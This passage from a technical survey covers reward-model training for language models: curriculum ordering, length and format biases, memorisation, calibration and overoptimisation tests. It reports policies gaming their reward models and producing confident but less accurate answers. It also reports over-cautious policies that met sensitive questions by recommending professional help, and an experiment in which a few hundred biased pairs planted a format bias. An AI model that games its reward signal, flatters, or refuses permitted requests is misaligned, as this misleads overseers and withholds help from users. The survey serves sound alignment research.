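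| Staged-Competence: three stages, growing pool in each, new reference each time | 9.9% |

The second row is the closest to a test of order alone. It accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points gained by the full method, and the harmful response rate fell for every combination of model and test set. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed. For the Llama model, it was 88.9% with shuffled data and 88.6% with sorted data, while the average harmful response rate fell from 22.2% to 16.5%. So order can change how a model behaves on unfamiliar prompts with little effect on its accuracy on familiar ones. The experiment has no hard-to-easy run, so some other effect of sorting could be responsible.

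The growing pool changes how often the model sees each comparison. When a fraction s of training is complete, the method samples from roughly the easiest √s of the data. A comparison at difficulty rank d, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), joins the pool when s = d². From then on, the chance of drawing it is proportional to 1/√s. Compared with an average comparison, the number of times the model sees it is

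∫ ds/√s from d² to 1 = 2(1 − d)

The easiest comparisons appear about twice as often as average, and the hardest tenth appear about a tenth as often as average. Over five passes, each of these hard comparisons appears about 0.5 times on average, so many never appear. Much of the gain in the fourth row could therefore come from dropping hard comparisons. Staged-Competence skews sampling in the same way within each third of the data.

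The conference abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that the full method reduces harmful responses by 16% and successful jailbreak attacks by 20%. The full paper, which averages three seeds, gives reductions of 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points. In single runs with Qwen3 models, the reduction in harmful responses grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 at 8 billion. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

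Kumar and colleagues also found that Staged-Competence produced an average margin about 2.5 times as large as ordinary DPO's, while held-out accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points. They interpret the larger margins as confidence. In an ordinary reward model, much larger margins with almost the same accuracy would suggest overconfidence, but none of these curriculum studies measured calibration.

A simple example shows how order could affect calibration. Suppose judges choose the better response in 95% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, but the reward model has no feature that distinguishes the two kinds, so it gives them all the same margin. If it trains to convergence on the hard comparisons last, the margin is 0.41, which implies a probability of 60% for every comparison. If it trains on the easy ones last, the margin is 2.94 and the probability is 95%. Shuffling equal numbers of both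 gives 77.5%, which is correct on average. Easy-to-hard training would therefore make this model underconfident about easy comparisons, and the reverse order would make it overconfident about hard ones.

### Whether to drop the hard comparisons

Gao and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a curriculum comes from sorting or from leaving out hard comparisons. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO on two datasets, using three seeds. When they sorted each dataset from easy to hard, performance rose and then fell as training reached the hardest comparisons. When they kept only the easiest 50% or 60% and shuffled them, the models did about as well as they had at the same point in the sorted runs, so sorting added little once the hard comparisons were removed.

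Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the decline, and neither did mixing random comparisons into every batch, which should have reduced forgetting. The best stopping point depended on model size. With one dataset, it came after 64% of the comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and after 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers conclude that the hardest comparisons are beyond the smaller models' abilities. Since a reward model judged the policies, those comparisons might also teach preferences that conflict with its scoring.

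A similar test in language-model pretraining had a different result. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took three curricula that had peaked before the end of training and retrained models on a shuffled version of the text used up to each peak. Training on the shuffled text beat ordinary random training, but training on it in curriculum order did better still. Choosing curricula with a strong early peak may have favoured the ordered runs. Even so, the result shows that data selection need not explain the whole benefit of a curriculum.

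Order may also affect how stable training is. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, the model trained in random order failed all 15 of its attempts at one point in training, while the model trained with the curriculum never did. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* found that differences in stability between orders shrank as models grew, so a large reward model may benefit less from a curriculum.

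Dropping hard comparisons also discards information. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback comparisons by the gap between the two responses' ratings, from largest to smallest, and used DPO until the gap fell below 0.5. For the last 7,387 comparisons, they trained the model to write the preferred response and ignored the rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, the resulting model had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, but it did worse on Arena Hard, at 16.6% against 20.4%. The ordinary DPO model came from another team, so the two models may differ in more than the training method.

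The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was sensitive to which comparisons got the different loss. It fell from 14.4% to 8.7% when Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next hardest tenth. The swap changed the order only slightly, but it applied DPO to the hardest comparisons. The drop agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that those comparisons do harm under a preference loss. Extending the different loss to comparisons with a gap below 1.5, about half of the dataset, cut the win rate to 3.8%.

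For an ordinary reward model, the nearest equivalent would be to leave hard comparisons out of the preference loss and use their preferred responses in a text-prediction loss, like the one in the Generalizable Reward Model. No one seems to have tested this.

### Building a curriculum and deciding when to stop

Before sorting comparisons by difficulty, it makes sense to test whether the hard ones help. A developer can train one reward model on the whole dataset and another on the easiest 60% to 80%, shuffling both. If the smaller set works better, improving or removing the hard comparisons will probably help more than sorting them.

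Ratings that come with the dataset take the least work to use as a measure of difficulty. Changing the scorer may make little difference, since Li and colleagues got almost the same MT-Bench score when they replaced GPT-4's ratings with those of an open reward model (8.45 against 8.48). Pang and colleagues got much better results with the dataset's ratings than with a reward model's score gaps, but they used a learning rate ten times as high for the ratings, so the comparison isn't fair. If the dataset has no ratings, training a model on one half of the data and scoring the other half works well, because a model's margins on its own training examples partly reflect what it has memorised. The developer should keep the sign of the margin so that likely labelling errors don't end up in the first stage.

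Before sorting, someone should read a sample of the hardest comparisons and some where the scorer strongly disagrees with the label. Wrong labels need correcting, and ties can be removed or given a target probability of 0.5, but genuine close calls should stay. This check can matter more than the curriculum. Kumar and colleagues examined two popular safety datasets with GPT-4o-mini and found that 82% of the preferred responses in one were unsafe and 87% of the rejected responses in the other were safe. They kept only 10,931 of 92,840 comparisons. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), which trains image generators, sets a minimum gap so that the model never trains on pairs too similar to tell apart.

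Three or four stages are enough for a first attempt. Kumar and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven, and found three the most stable. Some overlap between stages also seems to help. Li and colleagues raised the MT-Bench score from 8.38 to 8.48 by adding comparisons from the previous stage, equal to 20% of the current stage's size. Sorting by difficulty within each data source prevents the curriculum from becoming a sequence of subjects. Each comparison should appear equally often, and the learning rate should stay constant until near the end, or the curriculum will also give the hard comparisons less weight.

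Developers can't use the training loss to decide when to stop, because it will rise as the comparisons get closer, even if the reward model is improving, and no model's expected accuracy can exceed 60% on comparisons where judges agree only 60% of the time. They should instead save a checkpoint after each stage and several during the last one, and test them all on the same held-out comparisons, which should cover every level of difficulty. They should also test on out-of-distribution data, since accuracy on familiar data didn't reveal the effect of order in the safety experiment. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, they should try each of the best few checkpoints in a short reinforcement learning run.

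Once results start to fall across several seeds, the developer should keep the last checkpoint before the decline. They should then train a new reward model for the same number of steps on the same comparisons used up to that point, but in shuffled order. If the new model does as well as the checkpoint, the curriculum was only useful for choosing the data, and later versions can skip the sorting.

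## Finding out which features the reward model relies on

Two schedules can produce reward models that are equally accurate but rely on different features. In the safety experiment by Kumar and colleagues, sorting the data changed how a model behaved on unfamiliar prompts but barely changed its held-out accuracy. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* found something similar in small language models. Compared with random order, one curriculum raised accuracy on a test of wh-questions by about 9 percentage points on average, and another lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points, but no order helped on every test. Such changes may not show up in average accuracy, so developers have to test individual features to find out what a schedule changed.

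### Correlation with length

The simplest check is to count how often the reward model prefers the longer of two responses and compare this with how often people do. People favour longer responses too, choosing them 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, according to figures that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites from an earlier study.

For their *WorldPM* models, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comparisons, and people preferred the longer response in 600 of them. A reward model agrees with people on 82% of those 600 but on only 57% of the other 400. It therefore prefers the longer response 492 + 172 = 664 times. If the longer response comes first half the time, the counts are:

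| | Model predicts the first is better | Model predicts the second is better |
|---|---|---|
| First response is longer | 332 | 168 |
| Second response is longer | 168 | 332 |

φ = (332 × 332 − 168 × 168) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 0.33

The numerator is the product of the two cells where length and prediction agree, minus the product of the other two. The denominator uses the row and column totals and keeps φ between −1 and 1. For the human labels, the cells are 300 and 200 instead of 332 and 168, and φ is 0.20.

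A good reward model should therefore not have a φ of zero on this test set. Random errors pull φ towards zero, so a model with the same overall accuracy (72%) that was equally accurate on both groups would have a φ of 0.09. If φ is higher than for the human labels, the model is probably relying on length, or on something correlated with length, more than people do.

Very early in the *WorldPM* training runs on StackExchange votes, the model already got 82% of held-out comparisons right when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Predictions always correlated with length more strongly than human votes did, but the correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models. Markdown formatting showed the same pattern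 more weakly.

Wang and colleagues think the model first learns the pattern that fits most comparisons, and later learns features that fit both groups because of the exceptions. If so, a short training stage may end while the model still relies heavily on length. The curves also show that a shortcut can weaken without a new stage, provided the data keep including comparisons that contradict it. These runs did not vary data order, so they can't show whether putting the exceptions first would have prevented the early reliance on length.

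### Comparisons where style favours the wrong response

A correlation can't separate length from qualities that often go with it, such as completeness. The benchmark RM-Bench addresses this by presenting each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the richer style in the three Easy comparisons, the incorrect response has it in the three Hard ones, and the styles match in the three Normal ones. A reward model that relies only on content should do about equally well on all three groups.

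In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 Skywork comparisons and found a 45-point gap between Easy and Hard. They tried to close it by reweighting the training comparisons. To choose the weights, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies with a lower loss on a training comparison also tended to have a lower loss on the Hard group, giving that comparison more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They computed weights meant to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, then retrained on the weighted data. The table shows averages over five seeds.

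| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

Overall accuracy fell by only half a point, so comparing the two models by their averages would have missed that the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The experiment used no new comparisons, but about 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those comparisons. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

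The averages also hid a drop in Easy accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on the part of RM-Bench with questions that sound harmful but deserve an answer. The correct response to these questions is a full reply, and the incorrect one is a refusal. Hard accuracy on this part rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy means the bias has reversed, and here the model had started to favour short responses.

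Some curricula change how much weight training examples get as well as their order. The growing pool in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues gave easy comparisons extra weight, which alone could have shifted the model's reliance on style. Reporting Easy and Hard accuracy separately for each schedule, and for a shuffled run with the same weights, would help separate the effect of weighting from the effect of order.

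### Editing one feature at a time

To test whether a reward model relies on features other than length and Markdown, a developer can edit ordinary responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because the rewriter's style might raise or lower a reward model's score. For each feature, people judged 100 such pairs, with three judgements per pair.

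Four reward models trained on Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The paper calls this miscalibration, but it measures agreement with a majority vote rather than the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list structure, which people also liked. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

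*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes smaller edits. It removes only a pattern, such as bold text or a list, from each response and keeps the wording the same. A model without a format bias should choose the formatted version about half the time.

They also used these pairs to find out how little data it takes to create a bias. They started with comparisons from UltraFeedback, removed every one that contained the pattern, and added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred. They then trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

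| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong bias. This was unusually easy here because the rest of the data contained no formatted responses that lost, and format was the only difference within each added pair. The setting resembles the two-feature example, where nothing in dataset B could lower the weight on length.

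The biased pairs were mixed with the rest of the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do more harm at the end of training. But the same number of pairs would be a much larger share of a small final stage. For example, 500 biased pairs would make up 7% of a final stage of 7,000 comparisons, ten times the largest share in the table. A curated set is therefore worth checking for one-sided formatting, even when it is small and people labelled it carefully.

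Deleting formatted responses is a poor solution. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of the comparisons to remove both patterns, and accuracy on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Adding a loss term that penalized correlation between the score and formatting reduced both biases almost as much, and accuracy was 72.8%.

### Biases that persist in strong reward models

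More careful training data have not removed these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader at the time. For school mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the wordy version. But several newer models, trained on data curated to prevent length bias, chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

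All five models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Sycophancy persisted too. On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the models preferred a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user had suggested it. Three of the models came from the same Skywork training pipeline but started from different base models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. As with inherited values, the same preference data led to different biases in different base models, although these three also differed in size.

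Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. They averaged the final activations for responses with a feature, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p. Subtracting an activation's component along p gives

h′ = h − (pᵀh)p

Because the score is Wᵀh, the edit changes it by exactly −(pᵀh)(Wᵀp). Here pᵀh measures how strongly the feature appears in the response, and Wᵀp measures how much the scoring layer uses the direction p. If Wᵀp is near zero, p has almost no effect on the score, even though the activations may still contain the feature.

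*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that balancing the training data did not necessarily remove a misleading feature from a language model's activations. Word overlap between two sentences remained about as easy to detect as before, or became easier, while a punctuation cue became harder to detect. So when comparing training schedules, being able to read length from a reward model's activations doesn't show that the model relies on it. But if length can still be read, a later stage could make the model use it again by changing only the scoring layer.

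The edit reduced biases involving length and hedging, and for some models the position of an answer in a list. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.8 points. When the models picked the best of 64 responses to held-out chat prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The edit did not work for sycophancy, because making the model agree less with wrong suggestions also made it agree less with right ones. The researchers also found a weak preference for, or against, the style of particular language models. They expect this bias to be as hard to remove as sycophancy, because style is hard to separate from content.

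### What reward models memorise

The tests so far start from a feature that somebody already suspects. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, started from the training comparisons instead and looked for features that separate those a model learns in general from those it has to memorise. They used two datasets of conversations, PRISM and Community Alignment, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every comparison was in the training data of 20 models and missing from the other five. Its counterfactual memorisation is

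average P when the comparison is in the training data − average P when it is not

where P is again the probability of the preferred response. If P is 0.9 with the comparison and 0.3 without it, memorisation is 0.6. If P is 0.9 either way, memorisation is zero, because the other data already taught the model what it needed.

To explain these values, the researchers measured 84 features of each response, such as length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict each comparison's result from the differences in these features, then calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. For PRISM, the features explained 56% of the variation in P for comparisons in the training data and 52% for unseen ones.

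The strength of the person's preference was one of the best predictors of memorisation. When people strongly preferred one response, training on the comparison raised P a lot, but models that had not seen it did little better on it than on other comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that the models waste capacity on easy pairs, where increasing the margin is a safe way to reduce the loss. The loss for PRISM included the strength of preference, which could have encouraged this, but the pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it.

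The reward models also learned facts about how the datasets were made. PRISM's opening responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned which of these were generally popular. They did badly on unseen comparisons where a generally unpopular model had written the better response, and could fit such comparisons in training only by memorising them. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users and others in their English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

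On unseen comparisons, the models relied on length and compliance. They did well when people preferred the longer response or the one that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a brief reply or a refusal. This agrees with the *WorldPM* learning curves, although the two studies used different methods and data.

These results are correlational, and each estimate for unseen data comes from only five models. The reward models had 1 billion parameters, and a smaller check with 3 billion gave similar results. All of them were trained for three passes over the data to study memorisation, even though held-out accuracy peaked after one. Reward models are typically trained for one or two passes, so they may memorise less.

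A developer can use the same kind of regression to compare schedules with far fewer resources. The regression would predict each reward model's margin on a shared test set from the feature differences and the human choice. If the coefficient for length differs more between two schedules than between seeds, the schedule probably changed how much the model relies on length. Including the human choice matters because a model should score longer responses higher when they are better.

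### What this implies for starting with easy pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that wasted memorisation of easy pairs might explain why curricula have helped reward models. They did not vary the order of the data, so any conclusion about schedules is an inference, and their findings could support either order.

Starting with easy pairs looks risky if shortcuts such as length also favor the preferred response in those pairs. In PRISM, the comparisons that models got right whether or not they had trained on them typically had long, neutral preferred responses that fully complied with the request. A first stage made of such pairs would teach the reward model to favor length and compliance along with quality, as dataset A does in the two-feature example. Later stages would then need enough pairs in which the preferred response is short or a refusal to correct this.

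However, the models trained for three passes, so they could keep widening their margins on pairs they already ranked correctly. A curriculum would give them less opportunity to do this if it showed each easy pair once, near the start, and kept the learning rate high enough to learn from the close pairs at the end. Placing easy pairs last would give the models more opportunity, because those pairs would then have the final influence on the margins.

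A developer can easily check for this risk before training by computing how often the preferred response in each stage is longer, more heavily formatted, or from a model that usually wins. If the longer response is preferred 75% of the time in the first stage and 50% in the last, sorting by difficulty has also sorted the data by how well length predicts preference. Balancing these shares across stages would keep the curriculum from introducing a shortcut at the start and make any effect of difficulty easier to interpret.

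### Whether a later stage can remove a shortcut

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) planted misleading cues in the first training set of image classifiers and found that, in some settings, the classifiers still relied on them after later training on data without the cues. But *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that a modest change to the later data could correct much of an inherited bias. On one set of face images, changing the strength of a misleading correlation from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half with no loss of performance. Models inherited more bias when the cue was obvious and the later dataset was small. A reward model whose final training stage uses a few thousand curated comparisons meets both conditions, at least for a cue as obvious as length.

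In the closest direct test on reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned them on extra comparisons designed to contradict each shortcut. They took Skywork comparisons where neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They also mixed in some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to limit other changes. The gap between how often the reward models and people chose the biased response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points on average, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

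The average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 points for list structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. With only 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could be noise. The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original models favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery less. In the new comparisons, the response with the added feature always lost, which trained the model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. Adding the feature to both responses in some pairs, or to the preferred one in others, might prevent this.

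A second case concerns features that the later stage does not target. The reward model OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to correct several biases, but not format bias. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on their edited pairs, where 50% means no bias.

| Pattern in the response | FsfairX | After the corrective stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
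| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The bias towards bold text weakened but remained strong, and the bias towards lists grew. A mild preference for an affirmative tone became a clear dislike. With 200 pairs per pattern, most of these changes are too large to be chance, but the 2.5-point change for links could be.

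Some side effects of correcting a reward model may appear only after a policy trains against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a length penalty from a strong reward model's score and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the result. The policy's responses got shorter, as intended, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The paper also proves that no score on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. It recommends measuring several features in responses from the optimised policy.

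None of these experiments shows whether the corrective comparisons worked because they came last. A direct test would compare reward models trained on them last, first, or mixed in with the ordinary comparisons. It would evaluate each model on edited pairs for the targeted features and several others, and on responses from a policy trained against that model. If the mixture removed the shortcut equally well, a developer could add the corrective comparisons to the main dataset and skip the extra stage.

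## Measuring calibration and resistance to optimisation, and retraining

Tests of individual features show what a reward model responds to, but not whether its probabilities are well calibrated or how far a policy can optimise against it before quality falls. Several of the studies described so far tested resistance to optimisation, but almost none measured calibration before and after a training stage, or across models trained on the same comparisons in different orders.

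### Comparing implied probabilities with people's choices

To measure calibration, a developer takes held-out comparisons, converts each margin into a probability with the sigmoid function, and sorts the comparisons into bins of similar probability. In each bin, the average implied probability should match how often people chose that response. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

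ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|

n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b, N is the total number of comparisons, p_b is the average implied probability and f_b is the observed frequency. The table applies the formula to an invented reward model and 10,000 comparisons, always using the probability that people prefer the higher-scored response.

| Comparisons | Implied probability | People agreed | Gap (points) | Implied probability with margins halved |
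|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 55% | 53% | 2 | 52.5% |
| 2,500 | 65% | 58% | 7 | 57.7% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 63% | 12 | 63.4% |
| 1,500 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 70.4% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 83% | 13 | 83.0% |

ECE = 0.30 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.20 × 12 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.10 × 13 = 8.3 points

The model is overconfident in every bin. Halving all its margins cuts the error to about 0.4 points, while its accuracy stays at 61.8%.

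Many datasets list the preferred response first, which can distort this calculation because the first response would win 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids the problem by counting every comparison twice, once in each order. Using only the higher-scored response, as in the table, gives the same result if the bins are symmetric around 50%.

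A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score steps of reasoning, points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the average. A reward model that gives every response the same score does this, because it implies 50% for every comparison and is right half the time. The Brier score distinguishes such a model from a useful one. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The constant model would score 0.25, while the model in the table scores about 0.237 before its margins are halved and 0.228 after.

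Chance also inflates the ECE, because random gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. With the bins in the table, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.8 points on 10,000 comparisons and 2.6 points on 1,000. A one-point difference between two schedules on a small test set is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

What a calibration test measures also depends on the labels. In a benchmark such as RewardBench, one response is correct by design, so the bins show how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but not how often people would disagree. To measure disagreement, a developer needs comparisons labelled by people, preferably with several people labelling each one.

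### Rescaling the scores

Developers can often repair overconfidence without retraining. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on conversations with real users, then used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that sigmoid(a × margin + b) matches the observed outcomes. It fitted a and b on half of RM-Bench's Normal comparisons and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half.

For comparisons between two responses, b should be zero, because swapping the responses changes the sign of the margin and the two probabilities would otherwise not add up to one. That leaves a single factor that multiplies every score, like the halving in the table.

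A fair comparison of two schedules would report the ECE before and after fitting this factor to each reward model. If the difference between the schedules disappears after fitting, they only changed the scale of the scores. In the earlier example with easy and hard comparisons, rescaling on an equal mixture would bring both orders to 77.5%, the same as shuffled training.

Rescaling can't correct a model that is overconfident about code and underconfident about casual chat. A final stage with only one of these domains could cause this mismatch, so the ECE is worth computing separately for each data source.

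### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which *GRAM* used, limits overconfidence during training. With a share ε of the target probability moved to the rejected response, the loss for a comparison with margin m is

L = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(m) − ε log sigmoid(−m)

Since log sigmoid(−m) = log sigmoid(m) − m, this simplifies to the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the margin:

L = −log sigmoid(m) + εm

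Setting the derivative to zero gives sigmoid(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is

m = ln[(1 − ε) / ε]

With ε = 0.1, this is ln 9, or about 2.2. The same figure appeared in the two-feature example, where judges picked the worse response 10% of the time. Smoothing by 0.1 has the same effect on the average loss as reversing 10% of the labels at random.

This equivalence shows when smoothing will hurt calibration. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a response, and the dataset contains their individual choices. The ordinary loss already trains the model to predict the correct probability of 70%. Smoothing by 0.1 changes the target to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so the model becomes underconfident. Smoothing makes more sense when the dataset contains only majority votes or machine-made labels, which hide disagreement.

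In staged training, smoothing only the first stage may not be enough, because a later stage without smoothing can widen the margins again, especially if it makes several passes over a small dataset. A developer who wants calibrated scores should use held-out human choices to set the smoothing for the last stage.

### Calibration among high-scoring responses

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early study of calibration at Anthropic. The team trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between responses in a conversation. All the models first went through the preference pretraining that Askell and colleagues introduced.

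Reward models fine-tuned only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out data of the same kind. Models fine-tuned on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The choice of fine-tuning data can therefore affect calibration even when the earlier stages are the same. But since every model had the pretraining stage, we can't tell from these results whether that stage helped.

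Accuracy fell when Bai and colleagues considered only pairs of responses that both scored above a threshold, and it kept falling as they raised the threshold. They give three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. Close scores would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model, which should be right only 55% of the time when the margin is 0.2. Computing the ECE for high-scoring pairs alone would be a fairer test, because the ECE compares accuracy with what the margins predict.

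High scores matter most in reinforcement learning, since the policy learns to produce responses that get them. The reward models also made some very confident mistakes on examples written by people. In the three worst, the model strongly preferred a polished answer with misleading details to an honest admission of ignorance. The training responses all came from language models, so these examples were probably out-of-distribution.

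### Calibration before and after a stage

No published study seems to have trained reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and reported their calibration. The closest studies compare different starting points or training methods.

*RewardUQ* started some reward models from ordinary Qwen3 models and others from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. It then trained both kinds on three smaller preference datasets. The ECE on RewardBench was typically below 0.10. The clear benefits of the extra stage were higher accuracy and more predictions that were both confident and correct. However, *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly by rejecting any with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, which could hide an effect of the extra stage on calibration.

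*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports much larger changes for models with 32 billion parameters. Its models predict a probability for each rating, and the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good before measuring ECE on RewardBench.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Rating model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Rating model with an added tuning method | 90.9% | 5.2% |

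Accuracy rose by 21 points over the same three models, which explains some of the improvement in calibration, because a model that is usually very confident becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. The table also doesn't show whether a stage would improve calibration more at the end of training than at the beginning, because it compares training methods rather than different orders of stages.

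Closing this gap would take little extra work. A developer who already saves a checkpoint after each stage can test every checkpoint on the same held-out comparisons and fill in a table like the one above for each data source. Comparing the staged run with a shuffled run on the same learning-rate schedule, using several seeds for each, would show whether any change came from the order of the data.

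### Testing a reward model under optimisation

A reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary responses may still fail under optimisation. To test this directly, a developer can use the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues, training one proxy reward model on each schedule. The gold model labels the training comparisons for every stage, so that all the proxies have the same target preferences. If a schedule begins with noisy forum votes, the developer also has to recreate that noise, for example by reversing some of the early labels, because the gold model's labels would otherwise make that stage clean.

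Best-of-n sampling is the easier test to run. The developer draws a large pool of N responses to each prompt, scores them once with the gold model and every proxy, and ranks them by proxy score from i = 1 (lowest) to N. If n responses are drawn at random from the pool, the response at rank i is the best of them with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score for that n, so one pool is enough to draw the whole curve. The approximate KL divergence depends only on n, so comparing schedules at the same n also compares them at the same divergence.

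The whole curve of gold score against KL divergence matters because the better schedule can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the gold scores for two schedules follow the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If schedule A has α = 1.0 and β = 0.3, and schedule B has α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, A scores higher until d reaches 1, after which B does.

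| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, A | Gold score, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.77 | 1.01 |

A test with only four responses would favour A. At 256, A is already past its peak and B is well ahead.

In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a policy against each proxy, saves checkpoints and plots the gold score against the KL divergence. Comparing policies after the same number of steps would be misleading, because a proxy with larger scores weakens the KL penalty. Its policy may move further from its starting point and look more overoptimised just because its proxy's scores are on a larger scale.

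Bai and colleagues used a test that needs no gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores early in training, but later the model not used for optimisation gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test only catches errors that the two models don't share, and both halves of the data came from the same source.

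They also found a warning sign in the scores. Some of their early policies answered any slightly sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. These policies' harmlessness scores had moved into the upper tail of those in the training comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. A developer can make the same check for each domain without collecting any labels.

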